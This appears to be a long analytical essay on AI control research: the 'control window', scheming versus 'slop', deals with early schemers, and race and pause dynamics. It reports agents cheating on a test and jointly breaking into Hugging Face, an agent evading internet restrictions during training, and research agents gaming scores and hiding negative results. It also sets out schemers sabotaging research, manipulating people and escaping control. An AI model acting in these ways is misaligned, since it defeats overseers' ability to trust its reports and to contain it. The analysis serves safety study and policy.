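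Greenblatt takes the worry seriously but doubts that control does net harm. For him, an accident supports the argument only if control would prevent it, it would provoke a strong response, and it would carry little risk of catastrophe. The clearest case he can think of is a fairly weak AI that escapes and does obvious damage but has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. He finds this unlikely because a power-seeking AI has better options, such as sabotaging work, manipulating people, or waiting until it is strong enough to win. The outside world wouldn't see most of that, so without control it might never be caught.

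Kulveit replies that seeking power secretly is much harder than seeking it openly, and that even quite clever AIs will make mistakes. He expects accidents of every size, whereas Greenblatt doesn't expect public accidents, particularly deadly ones, until it is too late. They also disagree about what a company would do if it privately caught a model misbehaving. Kulveit doubts that any leading company would shut the model down.

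The Hugging Face incident supports some of Kulveit's argument. It was a public accident that happened while the agents were still far from being able to take over the world. OpenAI also reacted far more strongly to the break-in than it had to what its own staff saw in May. If OpenAI's monitors had been running and had worked as well as it says, the break-in might not have happened, and the public might have heard very little.

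On the other hand, OpenAI didn't play the incident down. It let outside investigators see its records and published a long account of its own mistakes. It may not have had much choice, because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The incident also doesn't refute Greenblatt's main claim, which is about AIs that deliberately seek power, because these agents were cheating on a test. Cotra fears that later agents will hide their actions better and that companies could conceal the problem instead of fixing it, so there may never be another warning as clear.

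Kulveit's objection is stronger against secrecy than against control. If a company had to publish every serious catch, as Redwood proposes, the world would get some of the warning an accident would give, without the damage. A published catch would probably frighten people less than a real accident, but people outside the company could at least try to judge how serious it was.

The objection also loses force when the window is short. An accident is useful as a warning only if people have time to respond, and a government too slow to act when a model is caught may also be too slow to act after an accident. The accidents most likely to help would come from weaker models, before the window opens. That is a reason to make sure the public hears about those models' failures, but safeguards during that earlier period can also prevent sabotage that would affect everything later.

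### Bargaining with a model that cannot win yet

*Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers pay misaligned models to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. A model strong enough to take over the world would probably refuse, but a weaker schemer may have no better option, so both sides could gain from a deal.

Control improves the developer's bargaining position by making the schemer's alternative to a deal worse. Suppose safeguards cut a schemer's chance of taking over from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. If the schemer cares only about its average gain, the smallest offer it should accept falls from 20 per cent of the value of a successful takeover to 1 per cent. The developer could then offer much less and still expect the model to agree.

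Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines a company in March 2028 whose model has fully automated software engineering. The safety team is rushing to prepare for a more capable successor and has no idea whether the current model is scheming. If the model agreed to tell them, they could find out in a conversation, even if months of tests might not reveal it.

A deal with a misaligned AI wouldn't need a new law or an international agreement. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a small group of developers, safety researchers or independent funders could start themselves, and suggests that such deals are relatively more valuable when there is little political will to do anything else. Bargaining therefore suits a short window better than any plan that has to wait for governments.

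The model would still have to believe the offer, and strict control makes that harder. A closely supervised schemer knows that its overseers can show it false information, so it has little reason to trust a promise of payment or a report that an earlier model was paid. The company could build trust by keeping small promises, but that takes time. A model that expects to be replaced within weeks by a successor with different goals has more reason to accept a deal, but the company has only those weeks to show that it keeps its word.

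## Does control matter if the main danger comes from later models?

Control can stop sabotage, expose scheming AIs and improve a developer's bargaining position, but these benefits mostly apply to AIs of roughly human ability. In January 2025, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that such AIs pose only a small part of the danger. He expects humanity to survive them in most cases and then build a superintelligence that it wrongly believes is safe.

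### Research that looks right

Wentworth starts with a deliberately oversimplified two-stage future. Companies first have early transformative AI and later have superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody has already solved some hard technical problems. Nobody yet knows how, so the early AI's main job is to help solve them. It can fail at this even if it has no harmful goals.

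He calls the result of this failure "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Suppose a company's alignment team asks its new AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI gives a plausible answer. The team has only worked on weaker models, and it can't test the answer by building a superintelligence because a failed test could kill everyone. It accepts the answer, the company goes ahead, and people discover the mistake too late or never.

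In one variation, the AI might flatter the team by finding clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. In another, the team might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get reassurances with subtle holes in them. Somebody might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but an honest AI can still be wrong about alignment. In other variations, the company's leaders never ask for the research, or want it only for show. One reader objected that no technical research can fix bad leadership. Wentworth replied that it can help, because once people understand a field as well as they understand electrical engineering, managers and regulators can get things right much more easily.

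Adding more stages doesn't remove the problem. Each generation of AI then has to help align the next, and a serious mistake at any stage can ruin the result. If there are five stages and each has a 90 per cent chance of going well, all five go well only 59 per cent of the time.

Wentworth argues that an AI could make real discoveries in physics and still produce slop about alignment, because training rewards whatever evaluators approve of. Evaluators mostly approve of correct answers when they can check them, but when they can't, they have predictable biases, and work that plays to those biases will sometimes score better than work that is right.

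*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops a similar argument in more detail. It assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming. Before a company deploys its next model, somebody has to estimate how likely that model is to be scheming. Developers can't safely measure this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and combine many results that share assumptions.

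That second task is easy to get badly wrong. Suppose people initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the next model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5 per cent overall, about fifty times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any single paper.

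Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AIs to be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that people miss. AIs also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. Other sciences often recover from bad judgement. For example, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments eventually led them to abandon the idea. But alignment researchers may not get a second chance if their mistake leads a company to deploy a dangerous model.

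### Why more time would not be enough

A longer window lets a company do more research, but it doesn't automatically help anyone tell good research from slop. Suppose 20 per cent of an AI's proposals for aligning superintelligence are right, and reviewers accept all the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 proposals, they accept 20 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so an accepted proposal has about a 45 per cent chance of being right. If the window is ten times as long and the AI makes 1,000 proposals, they accept 200 right ones and 240 wrong ones, and the chance is still about 45 per cent.

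If the reviewers accepted only 3 per cent of the wrong proposals, an accepted proposal would have an 89 per cent chance of being right. So extra time is much more useful if people spend it getting better at judging the work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions that experts can answer and other people can't, or on finished research that the model hasn't seen. Researchers could do much of this before the window opens.

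Carlsmith is more hopeful that AI can help. He thinks developers could first automate research they can check by experiment, then use that research to test and improve how they evaluate everything else. He also points out that many other fields have trouble evaluating AI's work, so companies have commercial reasons to get better at it. But he worries that they might solve the problem too late in a fast takeoff. On his view, a longer window would help with slop if companies used it to improve their evaluation methods in this way.

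### Shlegeris's replies

In a comment on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but found it "very unconvincing" as a reason to devote less than about 20 per cent of safety research to control.

Shlegeris's main reply is that stopping early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seems "quite robustly good". An escaped schemer could make the later danger worse, for example by pushing developers to build an uncontrollable superintelligence that they otherwise wouldn't have built. He admits that he hasn't justified a numerical estimate of how much this matters, partly because that would require a detailed forecast of AI development.

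Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of schemers as part of control. Researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that problem is technically simpler, but he hoped to do more work on getting useful research. He thinks getting good research from an AI that isn't scheming is worth studying, but he doesn't count it as control. This is a large concession, because Wentworth's typical disaster involves an AI that isn't scheming. Shlegeris answers that slop is probably much harder to deal with if the AI is also scheming.

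Finally, he thinks control techniques would probably reduce the risk from AIs that are "moderately superintelligent", though he admits the phrase is vague. He and Wentworth disagreed about an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. Shlegeris thought such an AI would struggle to keep a lie consistent if people asked for its reasoning and asked it the same question twice in different words. Wentworth was more worried about mistakes that arise naturally from training. If most experts believe something false and training has rewarded the AI for agreeing with them, it will give the same wrong answer both times. Shlegeris doubted that this would be very hard to fix.

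Another reply in the discussion, similar to Carlsmith's case for a smaller first goal, is that early AI only has to help build AIs trustworthy enough to replace human safety researchers. Slop is less likely to be fatal at that step, but someone still has to judge whether the replacements are trustworthy enough.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their central disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth didn't think this was a serious failing, since "not every debate is worth having", but it means neither of them has fully argued for the premise their conclusions depend on.

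Wentworth did list some reasons in the comments. The crucial AIs might arrive before companies run huge numbers of very capable ones. Simply reading an AI's chain of thought might still work well enough. The AIs might not scheme by default, or might fail to cooperate. Some of these reasons look weaker after 2026, when models' reasoning became harder to monitor and OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents weren't schemers, though. Slop could also still be the bigger problem even if scheming is more likely than Wentworth thought.

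### What the two-stage model implies

One of Wentworth's readers liked the two-stage model but wanted to see some numbers, so he made them up. Humanity has to survive both stages, so

chance of survival = (1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

With an early risk of 10 per cent and a later risk of 99 per cent, the chance of survival is 0.9 per cent. The reader supposed that spending a billion dollars on control would halve the early risk, raising the chance of survival to 0.95 per cent. Spending the same amount on alignment would cut the later risk to 98 per cent, raising the chance of survival to 1.8 per cent, which is 18 times the increase from control. The reader still wanted to fund both, because even a twentieth of a percentage point is a lot when everyone's survival is at stake.

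In each case, the billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving one stage. Now suppose that this still holds and the early risk is still 10 per cent, but the later risk is lower.

| Later risk | Chance of survival | Gain from control | Gain from alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.05 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 45% | 2.5 points | 15 points |
| 20% | 72% | 4 points | 8 points |
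| 5% | 85.5% | 4.75 points | 2.2 points |

Control is worth 80 times as much when the later risk is 20 per cent as when it is 99 per cent. Alignment is still the better use of money until the later risk falls below about 10 per cent, the level at which the two risks are equal. So Wentworth could be right that alignment should get more money even if he is far too pessimistic about superintelligence. But the comparison assumes that progress is equally easy on both problems. If nobody knew how to spend a billion dollars usefully on alignment, control would be the better use of the money at every level of later risk.

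If safety research lowers the risk from later models at all, control adds less to the chance of survival when the window is short. Suppose the later risk starts at 90 per cent and halves with every 15 years' worth of sound safety research. With Redwood's 30x model and three months of the window spent on set-up, a six-month window yields 7.5 years' worth of research, which leaves a later risk of 64 per cent. Using control to halve the early risk from 10 to 5 per cent then adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance of surviving both stages. A one-year window brings the later risk down to 32 per cent, and control adds 3.4 points. A three-year window brings it down to 2 per cent, and control adds 4.9 points. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real relationship between research and risk.

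Slop limits how much a long window can help. Suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance that all the research rests on a mistake nobody notices, and that the later risk then stays at 90 per cent. Even a three-year window would leave an overall later risk of 46 per cent, and more time could not bring it below 45 per cent.

The reader's calculation includes only control's effect on the early risk. Shlegeris's point about useful research implies that control can lower the later risk too. In the one-year example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a schemer ruins the research without anyone noticing, and that the later risk would then be 90 per cent. Preventing this lowers the overall later risk from about 38 per cent to 32 per cent and raises the chance of survival by about five points, compared with 3.4 points from halving the early risk. On these made-up numbers, protecting the research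 is the larger of control's two benefits, though it depends on the research being otherwise sound.

### Would control speed up the wrong research?

A different objection, from a commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, is that learning how to get useful work out of early AI may not help alignment catch up, because AI labour also speeds up capabilities research. The commenter thought any plan without some kind of pause has this weakness.

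Shlegeris replied that this is an argument against anything that gives developers more options at that stage, though he said that doesn't make it wrong. Greenblatt distinguished between getting useful work out of schemers and getting it out of AIs that aren't scheming, where the main difficulty may be checking the results. Research on getting work out of schemers speeds up capabilities only to the extent that schemers would have sabotaged capabilities work.

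So it matters which kind of research a schemer would sabotage more. Suppose it would spoil half of a company's safety research but only a tenth of its capabilities research. Safeguards that stopped all the sabotage would double the amount of sound safety research but increase sound capabilities research by only 11 per cent. If the schemer would spoil half of each, the safeguards would double both, and the objection would apply in full.

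A schemer may be more likely to sabotage safety research than capabilities research. It might want capabilities to outpace safety, and poor work on capabilities is easier to notice because the results have clear scores. But another reader pointed out that a schemer may have little reason to want a superintelligence built soon. The superintelligence might destroy the schemer along with everyone else unless it shared the schemer's goals or agreed to a bargain.

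The objection is more serious if scheming disrupts ordinary business. A company whose models kept sabotaging customers' work would have trouble selling them, and that might slow the whole industry. Good safeguards would remove this obstacle and make it more profitable to build smarter models, though it is hard to say how large the effect would be. Greenblatt's distinction still answers much of the objection to control. It answers less of the objection to work on slop, because better ways of getting sound research from honest AIs would probably speed up capabilities too.

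### What AI researchers could do in 2026

When Wentworth wrote his post, there was little direct evidence about how well AI could do alignment research. Several experiments have since tested this, and the results depend heavily on whether a computer can score the work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents could build on one another's code.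 The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures but eliminated none. The improvements carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure.

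Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching. The comparison wasn't fair, because the humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Perhaps more surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

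In another test, a slightly weaker model helped align a stronger one, as Wentworth's chain of AIs would require. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. On an automated audit of the ten failures, the resulting model closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for one small step up in capability, but the audit covers only failures that people already know how to look for.

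Anthropic first announced the study as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which better describes what the experiment tested.

Even research with a clear score can produce misleading results. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an earlier experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The copies had tended to exploit quirks of the small models and data they worked with.

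That method had looked like a near-complete solution until Anthropic tried it on a real product. The test was safe and took few resources. If the method had been meant for aligning a superintelligence, the equivalent test would have been the one that Wentworth says we must not fail.

### When nobody can score the answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on research questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power and web access to write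 a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the agents had handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

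Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw many of the same failures, but two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own approach to compare with the AI's. The project's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. Newer models might do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

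Chen and colleagues' agents and the main agents in this study ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the model's general ability can't explain why one set did so well and the other so badly. Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve and could try again whenever it fell short. The agents in this study had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer and when to abandon a bad one. They also had to write a paper fit for a top conference, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents only had to improve on an untrained model.

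The rejected papers aren't quite slop in Wentworth's sense, because they didn't fool anybody. The human graders and the AI reviewers both saw the problems, and the agents' own review process never accepted either paper. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented their results in the final papers. The experiment shows that models weren't yet good enough at this kind of research, which is a less dangerous failure than producing a convincing wrong answer.

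*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found something closer to what Wentworth fears. It examined AI agents on 100 research tasks, 70 of them open-ended. The agents' reports often looked correct, with plausible numbers and a sensible structure, but their methods were invalid. Some agents checked a result against itself, replaced the intended measure with another, or hid negative results. About a third of the recorded problems involved scientific integrity. Human evaluators could still find these faults, but a company with thousands of such reports and only a few months might not look closely enough.

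So the slop argument holds up fairly well for open-ended research and much less well for research whose results can be scored reliably. How much this matters for alignment depends on how much of the work people can turn into scored tasks. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, which includes designing benchmarks. He thinks developers could automate much of the other work without automating the conceptual work. Chen and colleagues' experiment fits this division, because people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks before the agents started.

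Scored tasks also suit control better. A company can check a training method that a schemer develops on a hidden benchmark, so bad work is easier to catch and safeguards can recover most of what the schemer would have spoiled. Even on such tasks, Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. A schemer might try harder than these agents did to avoid detection.

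In a six-month window, models like these could probably make a lot of progress on known failures such as deception and sycophancy. Chen and colleagues warn that progress may be slower on failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days, since each experiment would take much longer. People would still have to work out which dangers the benchmarks miss and whether the results apply at all to a much more capable model. Good safeguards would give them some protection from sabotage in the meantime, but they would do most of this work at human speed.

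## Can developers make the window longer?

Developers can partly choose how long the control window lasts, because a company with a useful, controllable model can keep using it instead of building the next one. How long it can do this depends on its lead time, which is how long a rival would take to reach the same capability.

In its 2024 essay, Redwood Research expected a few leading developers to reach transformatively useful AI one to three years before anyone else posed a large risk to the world. If the leaders kept their own models under control in the meantime, this lead might be long enough.

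The leaders could also use their models to extend the delay. Models could help assess risks in a way outsiders can follow, help governments enforce rules, and design restrictions that people find easier to accept, such as better ways of tracking chips. If the leaders were pressing ahead because of politics and no rival posed a real threat, Redwood's researchers hoped to use political support to gain at least a few more years. They thought delay would be somewhat harder to get than money or computing power, "but not much harder".

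### How far ahead are the leaders?

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. This is much shorter than Redwood's one to three years, but Redwood's figure measures how soon somebody else poses a large risk, rather than how soon open developers match a given level of capability. That risk might not arise until a rival runs a matching model without good safeguards or builds a stronger one.

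Epoch's figure doesn't measure the gap between the leading companies either. Several of them could be within weeks of one another while open models trail them all by four months, in which case the company in front would have only weeks to spare.

It also describes a race in which the leaders keep advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why a follower might take longer than its current lag to catch up with a leader that stops. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, but it slows as the follower runs out of methods to copy.

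In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research has a constant speed and diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Let *u* be the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, it catches up in

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

times its original lag. A follower that gets four fifths of its progress from diffusion has a *u* of 4, so it takes about twice its lag. Epoch's four months would become eight. If only half the progress came from diffusion, they would become about five and a half.

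Nobody has measured how much followers copy, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. In his full model, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up imply that the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

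A year would be at the bottom of Redwood's range. It would be enough for Redwood's example plan only if the company had set up its safeguards beforehand.

Leading developers might gain a little more time by guarding their methods. Halving diffusion in Gan's model raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by 25 per cent, as chip restrictions might, raises it to 13.5 months. Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost or assess whether it would work.

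### When to slow down

If a company can delay for one year, Carlsmith suggests using that year in the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". This is the period when frontier AI can radically improve people's ability to make AI safe, judge its risks and restrain its development, but can't disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place.

Carlsmith's sweet spot is close to Redwood's control window, and he associates the strategy with Greenblatt and Shlegeris, though he isn't sure they would describe it his way. His version covers more kinds of help from AI. For example, AI might be able to help rivals negotiate before it can do much alignment research, so each use could have its own sweet spot. Better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and AI can help build them.

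Carlsmith's argument for waiting until then is that a pause is more productive when AI can do much of the work. A year with a model that doubles the speed of safety research yields two years' worth of research, while a year with Redwood's 30x model yields 30. If the company waits too long, though, it will be working with AI that could already disempower humanity.

He has doubts about this argument because it assumes a fixed budget of restraint. Slowing down early might make it easier to slow down later, since companies and governments would have practised working together, built some of the enforcement machinery, and got people used to the idea. He writes that plans to race to the brink and brake at the last possible second "justifiably invite skepticism", because the company might not brake in time and the earlier racing would have built up momentum.

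Stopping at the sweet spot is also frightening, because the models there may be unable to take over only because of the countermeasures, and they are probably good enough at AI research to speed up capabilities greatly if allowed to. Carlsmith concludes that there is no decisive argument for saving restraint for the sweet spot, but that developers should keep the possibility in mind. The sweet spot might not exist, or developers might pass through it too quickly to use it.

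### What a month of delay buys

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* offers a way to compare an early pause with a late one. He follows one AI company through the same 18-month takeoff as in the overhang example, starting when AI fully automates software engineering. The company divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't already, is

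(*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of operating the current model, and *k* is the danger of each unit of added capability. Both change as capability rises. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger of the current model and every later one.

Slowing down therefore adds risk, because the company spends more months running each dangerous model, but it also gives the company more time to build up *S*. It reduces the danger from the capability gains themselves only through this extra safety knowledge.

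Most of the numbers are judgements. Gan takes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a system of outside risk assessments cuts the chance to 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve the same reduction. On this calculation, a month of research using 5 per cent of the company's computing power removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Putting all the computing power into safety makes the research only 2.7 times as fast.

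On these assumptions, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start, when AI has just automated software engineering. If the company moves its computing power from capabilities to safety research during the pause and then resumes its old path, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge becomes less useful as models improve. If productivity triples over the takeoff and half the early knowledge stops being useful, the best pause starts at about month nine. Even then, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than an immediate pause.

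This fits Carlsmith's advice better than it might seem to. Gan starts with an AI that can already automate a great deal of research, so he isn't recommending a pause before AI can help. But his results do count against going at full speed until late in the takeoff. Three quarters of the danger on the full-speed path comes in the last three months. After month 16.7, even a pause devoted to safety research increases the total risk, because the company runs a very dangerous model during the pause and little of the takeoff is left for the research to make safer.

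That last result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a real company. Gan assumes that the company keeps running its newest model while it waits, but a real company could go back to a weaker one. He also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If the danger continues, knowledge gained in a late pause is useful for longer.

Gan's model has no point at which safeguards stop working, so we can't use it to estimate how long the control window is, but it does show how much a year of lead might achieve. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the hazard for the whole industry below about 5 per cent a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from just running the final model would be 57 times that limit. Getting it below the limit takes nearly six halvings, each of which takes 2.9 months if all computing power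 goes to safety research. That is about 17 months of learning, and the company has 30 months for both learning and development.

A developer could spend the first year entirely on safety. It could then follow the original development path, which would by then need one eighth of the developer's computing power, and put the rest into safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan's fitted estimate. At exactly that productivity, the chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is 8 per cent. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which would be hard for any company to survive.

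If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the fitted estimate, no plan would let a company keep both promises. Gan's method for enforcing the risk limit would use 25 months of lead at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. The year-long plan also fails if half the early knowledge fades, even at the fitted productivity. So the time a company needs depends mostly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these terms.

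### Why companies would keep racing

Companies don't choose to delay, even though delay appears valuable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capabilities research and puts 5 per cent into safety. The hazard works as before, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys what all three stand to gain.

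Each of the three companies causes a third of the danger, but when it decides how fast to go, it ignores the danger it poses to the other two. It also improves its chance of the prize by arriving early. Suppose instead that a common rule set one pace for all three to maximise their joint expected value. A racing company will accept another month of delay only if the month removes 33 times as much hazard as would justify it under that rule.

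| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with an early arrival half as decisive | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Common rule allowing at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

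The pace in the first row is an input, because Gan chose how strongly an early arrival affects the prize so that three companies would race at that pace. The model is therefore not independent evidence that competition drives them. If competition does drive them, the other rows show how much the pace could change. Those results vary a lot with the number of companies and the value of being first, so the 69 months is not a forecast of what regulation would achieve.

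A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the slower pace wouldn't hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

As an alternative, Gan finds that if every company published its capabilities research immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing everything would end the race at home, but it would also give foreign rivals the methods that a leading country needs to keep secret to stay ahead.

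A foreign rival also limits what the common rule can achieve. On the 69-month path, only 0.06 per cent of computing power goes into capabilities research. In Gan's two-country model, a follower overtakes a leader moving that slowly after about 13.6 months.

### Can rival countries stop together?

In another essay, Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", where a company slows down but stays in front, and "dropping out of the race", where it slows down even though it will fall behind. One cautious company can do either without anyone's agreement. But a company can burn only the lead it has, which may be small if everyone is racing to build up a lead to burn. If it drops out, the companies still racing remain dangerous. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about national regulation slowing companies together, and he thinks slowing countries together is even harder.

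Gan finds that an agreement between two countries to pause would help mainly by letting the pause last longer. In his scenario, the leader starts six months ahead of the follower, and if both race, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80 per cent. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone and to 27 per cent if both pause. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, but a joint pause can last 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7 per cent.

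These figures assume that once one country completes the takeoff safely, it can end the danger from the other. If the second country still completes its own dangerous takeoff, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent. So most of the benefit depends on whether the first country to finish can prevent that.

An agreement also gets harder to maintain with time, even if both countries obey it. Their computing power keeps growing, so a follower that secretly restarts can catch the leader sooner. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the follower restarts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarts after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. This leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond, so both countries must pay for more monitoring. After 18.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement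 is worth to them.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

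At the start, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, so the monitoring doesn't have to be close to perfect. But the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as Gan's basic agreement lasts, so the pause would need much cheaper monitoring or larger benefits from cooperating.

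Gan admits that he chose the countries' payoffs for illustration, and they matter a great deal. He treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. In his example, a country that rushes alone to superintelligence faces a 50 per cent chance of extinction, compared with 10 per cent if neither rushes, so winning may not be worth the extra risk.

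The disagreement is largely about how dangerous a country thinks its own secret programme would be. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if one country cheats and 10 per cent if neither does. Cheating is then worth 3.2 to the cheat, and cooperating is worth 2.5. If we replace his 20 per cent with Carlsmith's 50, the value of cheating falls to 1.7, and neither country needs monitoring to deter it from cheating. With Gan's other values unchanged, cheating is worth less than cooperating once the chance of catastrophe if one country cheats exceeds 34 per cent.

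How governments act depends on how great they believe the risk is. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't take the danger seriously may rush ahead whatever its rival does. Convincing evidence of scheming could therefore help an agreement between governments last, as well as persuade a company to stop using one model.

### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the terms used by Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, the company might still burn a lead, but it no longer promises to drop out of the race. The change matters most in a close race, when developers are also likely to pass through the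 control window fastest.

In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training it used to prepare its latest models for release. In September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

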